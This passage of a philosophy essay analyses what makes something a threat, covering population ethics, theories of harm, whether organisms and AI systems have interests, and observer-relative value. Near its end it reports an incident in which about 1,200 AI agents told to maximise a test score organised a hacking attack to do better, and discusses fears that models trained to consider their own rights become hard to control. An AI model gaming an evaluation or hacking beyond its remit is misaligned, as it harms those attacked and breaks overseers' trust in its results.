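All of these definitions except extinction require a judgement about value. Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested to Greaves that a purely descriptive definition might have advantages. She considers whether it would help people who disagree about values, but is not convinced.

Suppose Anna thinks human extinction would be terrible, while Ben thinks it would be a mercy for other animals. If "existential catastrophe" just means premature extinction, they agree about which events qualify but disagree about how bad those events are. If it means a vast loss of value, they agree that existential catastrophes are terrible but disagree about whether extinction is one. Greaves doubts that either definition is clearly better for discussion. The first definition also leaves out permanent dictatorship, which Anna and Ben might both dread.

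Ben's view is a bigger problem for Greaves's own approach, which uses extinction as the standard of comparison. If extinction would not be very bad, an event could be as bad as extinction without being very bad. Greaves accepts this and says that people who share Ben's view would need a different benchmark.

### People who will never exist

Whether extinction would be very bad depends largely on population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that compares outcomes containing different people or different numbers of people. On the total view, the goodness of an outcome, as far as well-being goes, is the sum of the lifetime well-being of everyone who ever lives:

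V = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

where w₁ is the first person's well-being, w₂ the second's, and so on. An extra happy life makes the world better, other things being equal. On person-affecting views, outcomes matter only through their effects on particular people, and in the simplest form only people who already exist count.

The total view and the simplest person-affecting view can differ enormously on the size of a loss. Suppose a disaster painlessly kills eight billion people who would each have lived another 40 years, a loss of 320 billion years of life. Suppose also that humanity would have lasted another million years, with ten billion births a century. Then a hundred trillion people never live, and at 80 years each they would have had 8,000 trillion years of life. If those years would have been good, then on the total view the loss is about 25,000 times as large as the loss to people already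 alive. On the simplest person-affecting view, only the 320 billion years count, though losing them would still be the worst disaster in history.

The two views disagree completely about a case in which everyone now alive happily decides not to have children, and people look after one another and die content. On the simplest person-affecting view, nothing bad has happened. On the total view, the world has lost almost as much as it would have lost in the disaster. So a virus that made everyone infertile without anyone minding would be a terrible threat on the total view and no threat on the simplest person-affecting view. In a 2026 calculation about AI, Bostrom considers only people already alive.

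Person-affecting views seem plausible because someone who is never born isn't missing anything. But they have trouble with future people who will exist. Suppose a government uses up most of the world's resources, and people two centuries later have lives that are worth living but much poorer than they might have been. The policy also changes who meets whom, so these people would not have been born without it. On a narrow person-affecting view, a policy harms someone only if it makes their life worse than it would otherwise have been, so this policy does not harm them. On a wider reading, which Hurka also describes, an outcome can be good because it makes some individual's life good, even if that person would not otherwise have existed. But this reading includes the good lives that extinction would prevent, and therefore most of what the total view counts.

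Someone can reject the total view and still think extinction would be terrible for other reasons. The total view also doesn't imply on its own that extinction would be bad. Greaves notes that some people expect humans to harm other species so much that our early extinction would increase total well-being. Others hold a different view, that preventing suffering matters much more than creating happiness, and are less likely to think extinction would be bad.

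The total view needs something like the impersonal account, because people who never exist are not affected parties. But it differs greatly from Moore's view of empty worlds, because all the value it adds up is well-being, which belongs to somebody's life.

### Whether anything is simply good

Peter Geach argued in 1956 that the meaning of "good" always depends on the noun it describes. A red-haired pianist who is also a dentist is a red-haired dentist, but a good pianist who is also a dentist may be a terrible dentist. So "good pianist" does not break down into "good" and "pianist", and Geach concluded that nothing is just good. Judith Jarvis Thomson likewise argued that whatever is good is good in some way, for example as a toaster, with children or for teaching logic. If they are right, a researcher who calls extinction simply bad has said nothing true or false, unless she means that it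 would be bad for someone or bad in some other particular way.

Cosker-Rowland (2015), in *In defence of good simpliciter*, replies that ordinary people seem to talk like this all the time. They say it is good that Britain pardoned Alan Turing decades after his death. They also say it is good that the Nazis lost the war, and seem to mean more than that the defeat was good for many people. Geach's and Thomson's position would also turn some long-running disputes, such as whether democracy or equality has any value beyond its benefits to people, into arguments about nothing. That is a reason to ask for strong evidence before agreeing with them, though it doesn't prove them wrong.

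Richard Kraut accepts that "simply good" makes sense, but his book *Against Absolute Goodness* (2011) argues that nothing has this property, just as there is no phlogiston, the substance that early chemists thought burning things gave off. Arpaly (2013), a review with the same title, explains his reasoning. A person has a reason to seek a pleasure because it is good for her. Saying that the pleasure is also good absolutely gives it a second value that makes no difference. Kraut calls this "the problem of double value".

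He also thinks that belief in absolute goodness can make people cold. His example is a mother who believes that mathematical knowledge is good, period, and teaches her talented son mathematics without wondering whether it will be good for him. Arpaly doubts that the belief is to blame. We expect parents to be devoted to their children, and the same woman might not seem cold if we thought of her as someone who proves theorems. *How to Be a Friend of Absolute Goodness* offers the further reply that if thinking about absolute value spoils relationships, absolute value itself gives us a reason to stop thinking about it.

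Kraut allows that the beautiful one of Moore's two worlds may be better, though his view might seem to leave nothing to regret in the absence of people who never exist, since nothing is good for them. He compares "better" with "larger". One box can be larger than another without either having a property of largeness. Arpaly finds the comparison confusing. She thinks Kraut should say instead that we have overwhelming reasons to bring about one world and not the other.

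If Kraut can say that, so can someone who fears extinction. She could give up the word "good" and claim only that there are strong reasons to prevent the loss of humanity's future, whether or not the loss would be bad for anyone. To answer her, Kraut would have to show that there are no such reasons, and his doubts about a property of goodness don't show that.

### Regan against "good for"

Donald Regan thinks we should give up the notion of "good for". He begins with what it takes to make a choice. A creature with desires can rank them and have desires about them, as a smoker may wish not to want cigarettes. Regan thinks all this could happen in a very complicated machine. But an agent must also be able to ask whether her whole set of desires is worth acting on. No desire can settle that question, because every desire is part of what she is asking about. So anyone who regards herself as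 an agent must believe in some standard outside her desires, and Regan argues that this standard is Moore's "good".

Regan's example is Alice, who rescues a stranger from a burning building. A trained dog might do the same, but he thinks Alice acts as an agent only if she sees the stranger's life as something to be preserved, or something similar.

Regan thinks the problem remains even if Alice needs to see only that the rescue would be good for the stranger. Alice can describe in plain factual terms what would be good for him, such as another 40 years of health. But she can't learn from that description that she should aim at it, and whatever is mysterious about "good" is still mysterious in "good for". Arpaly asks Kraut a related question. Crabgrass can flourish too, so why is it good that people flourish, when it hardly matters whether crabgrass does?

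In *Why Am I My Brother's Keeper?*, Regan (2004) agrees that we should care about what happens to other people, but doubts that this is best understood as a duty to promote their well-being. He writes that much of what goes on in his own life has value, but that when he looks for some deep personal worth that would explain why it matters what happens to him, he does not find it.

The argument about agency is easier to resist than the question about crabgrass. Some followers of Kant find the standard in the value of rational beings themselves, though Regan thinks their argument fails. Regan also recommends that Moore's followers believe in the good only for practical purposes, and a critic can answer that needing to believe something does not make it true. If "good" and "good for" are equally mysterious, that alone gives no reason to prefer "good".

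Hurka tries to supply a reason by comparing two people. One believes that pleasure is good for people, that whatever is good for people is simply good, and that we should therefore promote pleasure. The other believes that pleasure is simply good and that we should therefore promote it. They recommend the same acts on the same basis, so "good for" seems to add nothing. Its defenders reply that it is relational. Hurka answers that this could mean two things. The value might depend on a relation, such as whether the person enjoys the thing, but then simple goodness can depend on the same relation. Or the value itself might somehow be a value-for-someone, and he cannot see what that would add.

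Hurka's opponents may say that without "good for" we cannot explain why it matters which of two people gets a pleasure. Hurka replies that the two pleasures are separate good things. If we give one person a slightly greater pleasure, we can still regret the loss of the other person's, because it is a good thing that could have existed and never will.

Kraut and Hurka argue in opposite directions, each starting with the notion he prefers and concluding that the other is unnecessary. Their arguments may show that ethics needs only one of the two notions, but they are a poor way to determine which. Abma, in *Good‐For and Good‐Simpliciter*, judges that conceptual arguments like these have not been decisive, and suggests starting instead from our considered judgements about what has value. The people who happily stop having children make a good test. Someone who thinks that nothing bad has happened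 to the world may have little need for impersonal value, but anyone who thinks the world has lost something enormous will have trouble naming a person who lost it.

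## Threat as a relation to the interests of whoever is affected

On the interest account, anyone who calls something a threat must be able to name who or what stands to lose by it, whether a person, an animal or perhaps a plant. This account suits philosophers such as Kraut, who denies that anything is simply good but accepts that things can be good or bad for people.

Stated precisely, x threatens y to the extent that x makes it likely that y will fare worse than y otherwise would. As a formula,

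T(x, y) = E(W if not x) − E(W if x)

where W is y's welfare, meaning how well y's life goes for y, and E is the expected value. Greaves's definition of existential catastrophe has a similar shape, but her V is the value of how everything turns out, while W belongs to one affected party. So we have to work out T again for each party. A positive result means that x threatens y, and a negative one means that x is an opportunity for y. If x gives y a 1% chance of an injury that would cost 50 units of welfare, and y was otherwise in no danger, T is 0.5, which is just probability multiplied by severity.

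Colton (2023), in *To Have a Need*, reaches a similar idea by asking what it is to need something. In one of his examples, you need to stay away from a bomb with a 70% chance of going off soon because going near it lowers the expected value of your life, even though you might walk past it unharmed. Unlike the formula, Colton also requires that your life without the thing you need be unsatisfactory, at least for a while, and not just worse. A billionaire who loses an auction for a second yacht may be slightly worse off, but she didn't need the yacht. The formula counts the rival bidder as a small threat to her, which is an odd use of the word. A defender of the interest account could borrow Colton's condition, but would then have to say how good a life must be to count as satisfactory.

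### Draining a lake

Suppose a council is considering a plan to drain a shallow lake and farm the land beneath it. If the council adopts the plan, a court might still intervene, so the chance that the lake will be gone in five years is 80%. If the council drops the plan, the lake still has a 10% chance of drying up in a drought. The welfare figures below are invented and use a scale from 0 to 100.

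| Affected party | Welfare if the lake survives | Welfare if it disappears | Expected welfare without the plan | Expected welfare with the plan | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fish | 60 | 0 | 54 | 12 | 42 |
| An angler | 70 | 60 | 69 | 62 | 7 |
| A farmer | 50 | 65 | 51.5 | 62 | −10.5 |

Without the plan, the fish has a 90% chance of a welfare of 60 and a 10% chance of 0, so its expected welfare is 54. With the plan, it has only a 20% chance of 60, so its expected welfare falls by 42, to 12.

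So the plan is a grave threat to the fish, a mild threat to the angler, who can drive to another lake, and an opportunity for the farmer. All three figures are true at once. The farmer can agree with every row of the table and still hope the council adopts the plan.

Adding up the last column to conclude that the plan does 38.5 units of damage assumes that a unit of welfare means the same for a fish as for a farmer, and that one party's gain can make up for another's loss. Both assumptions need an argument, and someone who makes them has already accepted much of the total view. The council can learn from the interest account who would lose and how much, but not what to do.

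If a farmer fishes on Sundays, the plan might improve her life as a whole while ruining her weekends, and we could say either that it threatens her or that it doesn't. Donato and Barton dealt with this by treating the danger to Paul's clothes separately from the danger to his body. Colton's example is a painful dentist's appointment, which threatens your comfort tomorrow but makes the following months better by a larger amount, so you don't need to skip it.

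We also have to decide whose probabilities to use, as in the example of the two neighbours and the asbestos. Colton imagines that you drink from one of two cups, then learn that one of them contained a deadly poison, and he asks whether you need an antidote. He measures welfare needs by objective chances, so if you happened to drink the clean water, your welfare doesn't depend on getting one. But you do have the goal of improving your odds, given what you know, and an antidote would serve that goal. We can likewise measure threats by objective chances or by the odds given what someone knows.

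### What a harm is compared with

The formula rests on the most widely discussed theory of harm, the counterfactual comparative account, which holds that an event harms someone if she would have been better off without it. Peet and Pitcovski (2022), in *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value*, state it as a matter of degree, so that the better off she would have been, the greater the harm. The account explains well why death can be bad for the person who dies. A dead woman feels no pain or distress, but if she would have had twenty more happy years, her death was bad for her because it deprived her of them.

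Rabenberg, in *Harm*, discusses two alternatives to the comparative account. On the historical view, which Judith Jarvis Thomson once defended and later rejected, a harm leaves someone worse off than she was before. Seana Shiffrin makes no comparison and thinks of harm as a condition that seriously conflicts with a person's will. The historical view has trouble with a thief who steals a cheque from the post. The woman expecting the cheque is no poorer than she was before the theft, but the thief has plainly harmed her. The comparative account counts the theft as a harm because she would have been richer without it.

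Whether an action harms someone depends on what would have happened otherwise, and it can be hard to decide what that is. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) uses the example of Alice, who decides not to give Bob a set of golf clubs. People don't normally give away golf clubs, so the natural baseline is a world in which Bob gets none, and Alice's decision does him no harm. But if she was obliged to give him the clubs, the baseline is a world in which he gets them, and her decision harms him.

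Whether Alice had an obligation looks like a value judgement, and it can decide whether we say she harmed Bob. This is awkward for an account that is supposed to leave the judge's values out. Stating the baseline openly helps in part. Bob is worse off than he would have been with the clubs, and no worse off than if Alice had never thought of giving them to him. Everyone can accept both statements, but people may still disagree about which comparison should count as harm, and the account alone can't settle that. Anthropic's higher weapons threshold partly avoids this problem by specifying its baseline, the best models of 2023.

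The comparative account also has difficulty with pre-emption, in which one cause produces an effect before another can. Suppose Batman drops dead of a heart attack, and a moment later his body is hit by a flaming cannonball that would have killed him if he had still been alive. He would have been no better off without the heart attack, so the comparative account implies that the heart attack did him no harm. Immerman notes in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem* that this problem has led some to suggest giving up the notion of harm altogether.

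*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) points out that cases like this had already defeated the simple theory that a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened. The paper proposes using causal models to solve the same problem for harm. Its model treats "died of a heart attack" and "killed by the cannonball" as separate variables, so the order of events shows which of them killed Batman. The heart attack caused his death even though he would have died anyway. A causal model doesn't settle by itself whether there was a harm, but the paper argues that people can't debate the question properly without one. *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* stays closer to the original theory and gives special weight to the alternatives relevant in the situation.

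Suppose we know in advance that both the heart attack and the cannonball are coming, and that Batman's future would be worth 100 units if neither came. Preventing only one of them would gain him nothing, so by the formula each is a threat of 0, although he is about to die. This problem is easy to miss when we look back at a harm. Neil Feit has suggested that several events can harm someone together when none of them does so alone, and his suggestion works well here. If x stands for the two events together, T is 100.

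The zeros are still useful, since a cardiologist who can't stop cannonballs can learn from them that her treatment won't save Batman. But someone who checked the dangers one at a time would conclude that he was safe. The same mistake is possible with two AI companies, each of which would build a certain dangerous system if the other held back. Either company could say, perhaps truthfully, that its own project adds almost no danger, even though the two projects together might threaten everybody.

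Some philosophers think the comparative account fails even in ordinary cases. LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026) summarises Adam Wingårdh's argument that in most standard cases of harm, it is neither true nor false that the victim would have been better off. For example, if a mugger had not broken a man's arm, the man might have walked home safely or stepped in front of a bus. Peet and Pitcovski add that if physical processes are as chancy as our best theories suggest, the standard approach to "what if" questions leaves the value of any event for a person indeterminate, anywhere from terribly harmful to highly beneficial. They argue that to avoid this, defenders of the comparative account need a theory that lets them ignore untypical possibilities.

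The formula for threats is less exposed to this objection. It averages over what might have happened, so it doesn't require a fact about what would have happened to the man with the broken arm. The bus adds very little to the average because it is so unlikely. The interest account is therefore more secure as a theory of danger than as a theory of harm already done.

### Whether interests need a valuer

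The table has a row for fish but none for reeds. Draining the lake would kill the reeds too, but reeds don't care about anything, and it isn't obvious that they can be made worse off.

In *Respect for Nature* (1986), Paul Taylor argued that every organism has a good of its own. A reed takes in light and water, grows, repairs damage and reproduces, and these activities together tend to keep it alive. Conditions can therefore be good or bad for the reed even though it has no attitude toward them. Something can be in a creature's interest even if the creature doesn't care about it, much as clear liquids were good for Railton's traveller Lonnie, who wanted only milk.

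Taylor believed that organisms have a good and that we ought to respect them, but he thought the second claim needed its own argument. The interest account requires only the first claim. If Taylor is right about that claim, oxygen really did threaten the anaerobic microbes, and fire threatens Donato and Barton's plant whether or not the plant is averse to burning.

The best-known thought experiment in this area comes from a 1973 paper by Richard Routley, who later took the name Sylvan. The last man on Earth, knowing that no other people will ever live, destroys every living thing he can. The killing can be painless. Routley was arguing against the view, which he thought dominated Western ethics, that people may do as they please if they harm no other person and do themselves no lasting damage. On that view the last man does nothing wrong, a conclusion Routley expected his readers to reject.

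On the interest account, what the last man does is bad because it harms a great many animals and plants. This explanation is simpler than appealing to value that exists from no one's standpoint, which people sometimes take the story to support. An argument for such impersonal value would need a case with no victims, as in Moore's version. The last man might, for example, spend his final years blowing up mountains on a lifeless planet. Anyone who minds this much less has some reason to think that the animals and plants were what mattered in the original story.

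The reaction might also be to the man himself, since wanton destruction is ugly to watch. We can check this by replacing him with a wildfire that does the same damage. If the result still seems bad, his character can't fully explain the reaction.

Holmes Rolston and J. Baird Callicott disagreed for years about whether there can be value with nobody there to value anything. Rolston thought there can. A tree seals its wounds and makes chemicals that deter insects, and Rolston held that it is defending a good of its own, a kind of value that existed long before there were minds to appreciate it. Callicott, drawing on David Hume, held that all value comes from the feelings of conscious beings. He still thought nature could be valuable apart from its usefulness, because people can value a whale for its own sake and not for its oil. Rolston complained that Callicott's view made natural value like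 the light in a refrigerator, which is on only when someone opens the door.

Callicott can answer that the people who hear the story are conscious and value the living world the last man destroys. Rolston can reply that the trees lose something regardless of who hears the story. But both agree about the biology, including that drought kills trees and that trees have ways of resisting it. If "bad for the tree" works like "poisonous to dogs", it describes a relation that needs no valuer, and they disagree only about whether anyone has a reason to mind. If calling something bad for a tree also implies that it matters, Callicott's view would leave trees without interests until somebody cared about them.

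Elliott Sober raised a more troublesome objection in 1986. If needing water to survive is enough to give a plant interests, then artefacts should have interests too, since they also need things to last, as a car needs oil. But a badly maintained car does not seem to be an affected party in the same sense as a badly treated horse.

Taylor answered that a machine's purposes come from the people who make and use it, while an organism's purposes are its own. This distinction fits cars better than broiler chickens, which breeders have shaped to suit human purposes but which still have a good of their own, often one that conflicts with those purposes. John Basl and Ronald Sandler have raised a related problem for some philosophers, who explain what is good for an organism by the functions that natural selection gave its parts. Designers also select parts for what they do, so the same explanation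 would give artefacts a good as well.

Another reply bases interests on how organisms work rather than where they came from. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, traces value to self-production. A living thing continually rebuilds its own molecules, membranes and tissues, and it dies if the process stops. It therefore has to seek some conditions and avoid others. A thirsty animal looks for a water hole, but a river does nothing to refill itself in a drought. On this view, a car has no interests because it doesn't rebuild itself. Someone who holds the view should be willing to say that a robot that found its own fuel and replaced its own parts might have interests.

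Peter Singer holds that only beings able to suffer or enjoy things have interests. He says that a mouse, unlike a stone, has an interest in not being kicked down the road. This criterion excludes the car, as well as the reeds, the anaerobic microbes and nearly everything else Taylor wanted to protect. The fish would stay in the table if fish can feel pain, as much of the evidence suggests.

One could also accept Sober's conclusion and say that cars have interests, but in a thin sense that gives nobody a reason to care. Arpaly's remark that it hardly matters whether crabgrass flourishes suggests a similar view. But ordinary usage gives some support for treating cars differently. People say that rust is a threat to a car, but they stop saying so once its owner sends it to the scrapyard, which suggests that they meant a threat to the owner. Starvation, however, still threatens a dog that nobody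 wants. An unwanted oak in a drought is harder to classify, and Taylor and Singer would disagree about it.

### AI systems as affected parties

Taylor wrote in 1986 that the difference between organisms and machines might not hold for artificial intelligence, and that it was best to keep an open mind. AI companies now publicly disagree about this.

On 8 October 2026 Anthropic announced new rules for people who use its Claude models. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) mentions abusive behaviour toward the models alongside changes on subjects such as propaganda and elections. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* reports that the rules forbid "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior". The ban took effect on 12 November and covers only extreme cases, in which people are repeatedly cruel to a model for no discernible purpose, and not ordinary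 frustration, dark fiction or research. According to Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* (2026), the company will enforce it mainly by having Claude end the conversation, which two of its models could already do in 2025. When Anthropic introduced that feature, it said it was highly uncertain whether Claude had any moral status, but wanted to take precautions that were easy to take in case its models had welfare to protect.

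The formula needs one more term to express this reasoning. Let q be the probability that the model has any welfare at all. Then

T(abuse, model) = q × (the expected loss of welfare if it has any)

If q is 1% and the loss would be 20 units, the threat is 0.2. That is small, but it takes a user almost no effort to stop insulting a chatbot. The new term is unusual because the uncertainty is about whether there is anybody for the abuse to harm, whereas in the lake example it was about what would happen to the fish.

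Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, writes in *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (2026) that AIs do not feel or suffer and have no preferences of their own. He makes three objections to Anthropic's approach. First, Anthropic trains Claude on a document that treats its moral status as an open question, so when Claude expresses uncertainty about that status, it is only repeating what it learned. Second, the same document encourages Claude to imitate human traits, which makes Claude seem to have a self. Third, consciousness probably depends on being alive, because it evolved to help organisms keep themselves alive.

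Suleyman's point about training is a good reason not to treat a model's statements about its inner life as evidence, but it applies equally to a model trained to deny having an inner life. The biological argument bears more directly on whether AI has interests, though Suleyman grants that the science of consciousness is unsettled.

He also fears that a system trained to think it may have rights would be very hard to control. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026) reports that, after the ban, he called efforts to protect the welfare of models "very dangerous" and said Microsoft would not make them while he was there. If he is right, the precaution threatens people. That would be a strong reason to train models differently, but it would not show that they have no interests, just as the danger of letting a tiger out doesn't show that the tiger has no interest in getting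 out.

Suleyman and Anthropic may disagree less about values than the argument suggests. The Los Angeles Times' *If we say AIs deserve rights, it could start to believe it* (2026) reports that he would change his mind given new evidence. He also said that if consciousness began to emerge in training, he would call for everyone to stop developing AI until they could design consciousness out. So he seems to accept that an AI able to suffer would matter. He and Anthropic mainly differ over how likely it is that such an AI exists, and over how training a model to consider that possibility affects human control.

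Heylighen agrees with Suleyman that language models are not affected parties, because they do not produce themselves. They produce text for people and get their goals from users' requests. He concludes that they have no drive to preserve themselves and cannot suffer.

AI agents carry out long tasks with little supervision. Suleyman's essay describes an incident in which about 1,200 of them, told only to maximise their score on a test, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and organised a hacking attack to find out how to do better. One agent was told to proceed only if it accepted what the agents called "permadeath". That instruction fits Heylighen's claim that such systems have no built-in drive to survive, but the incident also shows how persistently they can pursue a goal that somebody else gave them.

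Colton distinguishes what a person needs for her goals from what she needs for her welfare. A smoker needs a match to light a cigarette, but her life may go better if she doesn't find one. If an engineer switches off one of these agents halfway through a task, he frustrates its goal. AI researchers who study an agent's "attainable utility" measure roughly this kind of loss. Whether he also harms the agent depends on whether it has any welfare, and we can't tell that from its persistence alone.

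### Changing what threatens an agent

If an agent's goals count among its interests, an engineer can change what threatens it by changing its goals. Researchers have tried to use this to make conflicts between AI systems less harmful. The threats they study are speech acts, like the gangster's demand to the shopkeeper, but each works by pointing to a loss the target wants to avoid.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Bob, who lets an AI agent make some of his business decisions. Alice announces that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. If the agent refuses and Alice carries out her threat, she wastes $100 and Bob's business suffers.

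Bob can prepare for this by giving his agent a surrogate goal, an additional goal that makes it care as much about Alice burning $100 as about Alice spending $100 on hostile advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn her money instead. She has the same chance of getting her way as before, and if the agent refuses and she burns the money, Bob loses nothing.

The agent has to care about the two outcomes equally. If it cared less about the burning, Alice would do better to stick to the advertisements. If it cared more, she would have a more effective way to push Bob out of the market. She also has to believe that the agent will respond this way. Even then, she is only indifferent between the two threats, so she might still choose the advertisements. Oesterheld and colleagues mention that Bob could make his agent slightly less willing to give in to threats against his real interests, but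 they tested the version with equal concern.

Under the formula, burning $100 of Alice's money does not threaten Bob before or after the change. It does not threaten the agent's goals before the change, but afterwards it threatens them as much as the advertisements do, although the burning itself is no different.

The researchers tested this on 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a money-burning threat that would cost the threatener the same amount. They compared four methods for getting a language model to give in equally often to both. In the first, they explained surrogate goals to the model and asked it to adopt one. In the second, they fine-tuned a model (trained it further on examples) to respond to both kinds of threat alike. In the third, a model checked whether a scenario contained a money-burning threat, rewrote any such threat as an ordinary one, and then responded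 to the rewritten version. The fourth used the same three steps, but with a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

Fine-tuning and one of the three-step methods matched the two kinds of response about equally well, and both did far better than simple instructions. The researchers also checked for side effects, because Bob doesn't want an agent that protects banknotes when nobody has threatened him. The three-step approach had the fewest, since it changes the model's answers only when it detects a money-burning threat.

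Its success raises a doubt about whether the agent's interests have really changed. Each step takes place in a separate conversation, so the model that decides whether to give in reads only about hostile advertisements and never learns that Alice threatened to burn money. This separation is deliberate, because a model that knew the threat would cause no real harm might be less inclined to give in. The system as a whole behaves as if it cared about burning money, though no part of it needs to care about that. The behaviour is enough for Bob's purposes, but to tell whether burning money has become bad for the agent, we would need to know what, if anything, the agent cares about.

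## Threat as relative to the values of the person judging

People who call something a threat without saying to whom usually reveal which outcome they themselves would hate. Paul's enemy Vladimir can say that an unstable ceiling threatens Paul and feel no urge to warn him. But if Vladimir said only "that's a threat", listeners would expect him to want something done about it.

On the observer-relative account, the judge's own values are part of what a threat claim means, so the same sentence can be true when one person says it and false when another does. This is a stronger claim than the familiar point that people with different values worry about different things, which every account can accept.

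*Dispositional Theories of Value* by Smith, Lewis and Johnston (1989) opens with a puzzle that gives the account some support. Moral judgements seem to express beliefs, yet anyone who makes one also seems bound to have some motive to act on it, and motives consist partly of desires. But a belief about a ceiling could apparently exist in someone with no relevant desires. If calling the ceiling a threat expresses a belief about one's own values, it is easier to see why the belief comes with a motive.

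### The father and the stranger

In 1982 the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen proposed that an outcome can be worse from one person's position than from another's without either being mistaken. Hammerton (2020), in *Relativized Rankings*, credits Sen with the first moral theory of this kind and illustrates it with a case. A brown snake has bitten Kimbo's daughter and two children he doesn't know. Kimbo has one dose of antivenom. His daughter needs all of it to survive, while each of the other children needs only half.

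Suppose a nurse proposes to split the dose between the other two children. To say whether her proposal is a threat, we can adapt the formula from the interest account:

T(x, j) = E(V if not x) − E(V if x)

Here j is the judge, and V is the value, relative to j, of how everything turns out. Let each child's death count as a loss of 1, except that relative to Kimbo, his daughter's death counts as a loss of 3. These weights are invented.

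| Judge | Loss if the daughter gets the dose | Loss if the nurse splits it | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimbo | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| A stranger | 2 | 1 | −1 |

So the proposal is a threat relative to Kimbo and an opportunity relative to the stranger, although the two of them agree about the venom, the doses and what each child stands to lose. On the interest account, the proposal threatens the daughter and helps the other two children, but there is no overall verdict. Sen's approach adds an overall verdict for each judge.

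Kimbo ranks the outcomes by their moral value relative to him, not by his self-interest, though his daughter's death would also be bad for him because he would grieve. Hammerton distinguishes the two with a case in which a murderer will kill Azra and another person unless Azra kills someone innocent. Killing may be better *for* Azra, since she survives, and still be morally worse *relative to* her.

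Philosophers became interested in Sen's idea mainly because of cases of killing. Many people think you should not murder one person even to stop somebody else from murdering two. If a murder is equally bad whoever commits it, a theory that tells everyone to bring about the best outcome seems to require the murder. Sen answers that an outcome in which you are the murderer can be worse relative to you. In his lecture *Objectivity and Position* (1992), he says that Othello cannot view Desdemona's death as others can, because he strangled her. Howard argues in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* that a theory of this kind can forbid such murders without relative value. If he is right, the murder cases support Sen's idea less than they seemed to.

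### Position and attitude

Sen insists that a judgement can depend on position without being subjective. The moon looks small from the Earth, and anyone here can confirm it. Likewise, any parent in Kimbo's place should rank the outcomes as Kimbo does, even one who feels nothing. So on Sen's proposal, threats depend on how the judge is related to the people and events involved, not on whatever values the judge holds. Two strangers with the same relation to all three children should reach the same verdict, even if one of them dislikes children.

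Someone could reply that a person's values are part of her position. Sen discusses how much a "position" should include, using the example of a terrified man who sees a rolled umbrella and takes it for a gun. If we count his terror as part of his position, what he seems to see is objective from that position, because we can explain why someone in his state would see a gun. If we specify only that he is looking at an umbrella in good light, he has made a mistake. We face the same choice with threats. If we count all of a judge's attitudes as part of her position, she cannot be wrong about values, but then neither can a paranoid person.

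Regan (1983), in *Against Evaluator Relativity*, doubts that moral positions work like physical ones. Sen had pointed out that Mount Everest may be beautiful from five miles to the south but not from five miles to the east. Regan agrees, but attributes this to the different patterns of light that reach the two viewers, so that they see different things before either judges what is beautiful. If a boy breaks his leg, his father might call it terrible, while a stranger says it is a shame but not as bad as all that. They are judging the same broken leg, and Regan can find no "moral light" that reaches them differently. The closest he can get to Sen's idea is that the father ought to care more than the stranger does, which he considers a different idea.

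Regan also raises a problem about advice. Suppose morality requires each parent to produce the outcome that is best relative to that parent. If Kimbo asks the mother of one of the other children what to do, she should tell him to split the dose, even though she knows that the same morality requires him not to. Warnings would have the same problem. She could truthfully tell Kimbo that the nurse's proposal is no threat, but he would be foolish to rely on that.

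### What "relative to" could mean

Mark Schroeder (2007) makes the more basic objection, in *Teleology, Agent-Relative Value, and ‘Good’*, that "good relative to" is a technical phrase that matches nothing in ordinary English. It can't mean "good for", because keeping a promise may be bad for the person who keeps it and still be what she should do according to the theory. "Good from her point of view" is no better if it means that she thinks it good, because then Kimbo and the stranger have contradictory beliefs about which outcome is better, and at least one of them is wrong.

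Schroeder illustrates this with a parody theory, on which each person should bring about as much as possible of what is orange-relative-to that person. Nobody knows what this means or is tempted to believe it. He argues that unless we already understand "good-relative-to", replacing "orange" with "good" only makes the theory sound more attractive.

The word "threat" presents the same difficulty. "A threat to Paul" names the person affected, and "a threat according to Paul" reports his opinion. The observer-relative account needs a different phrase, one that means a threat relative to Paul's values.

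Michael Smith tries to supply the missing meaning in *Neutral and Relative Value after Moore* (2003), which holds that when I judge something good I judge it to be good-me, and when you do so you judge it to be good-you. Hammerton describes the kind of theory behind this, on which judging one outcome better than another means judging that you would prefer it if your preferences were maximally informed, coherent and unified. On this theory, when I call something a threat I mean roughly that it could bring about what I would want to avoid if I knew all the facts and had sorted out my priorities. The theory also helps with the puzzle about motives, since a reasonable person who believes she would want something prevented under those conditions will tend to want it prevented.

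In Smith's version, people can be wrong about what threatens them. A man who smells gas and mistakes it for cabbage isn't worried, but he would be if he knew what it was, so the gas is a threat by his own values. A woman might also discover that one of her fears depends on a priority she would drop if she thought it through.

It is harder to say how far people's verdicts would differ. If everyone's preferences became the same once they were fully informed and coherent, "threat" would still refer to each speaker's ideal preferences, but all speakers would agree. Hammerton calls such a theory relative only in a weak sense. In his 1994 book *The Moral Problem*, Smith argued that people presuppose this kind of convergence when they talk about reasons. Nobody is fully informed, so we can't check directly whether preferences would converge.

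Cullity (2015), in *Neutral and Relative Value*, answers Schroeder in another way. He begins with two parents whose children compete for a job. The mother whose daughter gets it celebrates, and the father whose son doesn't is disappointed. A critic can say that the parents are judging different things, the daughter's success and the son's failure. So Cullity then supposes that both children get equally good jobs. Each parent can see that both pieces of news are good, but it is fitting for each to celebrate only their own child's.

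English has words for what it is fitting to feel or do, such as "praiseworthy" and "desirable", and Cullity notes that some of them depend on who is responding. A plate of oysters is desirable for a person who will enjoy it and not for one who won't. He proposes that something is good relative to you if it is fitting for you to favour it. Regan's "rather different idea", that the father ought to care more, thus becomes the meaning of relative value. The proposal also separates relative value from opinion. If depression leaves a mother unmoved by her daughter's success, her lack of feeling counts as a symptom because the success is still worth her celebrating.

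### What merits fear

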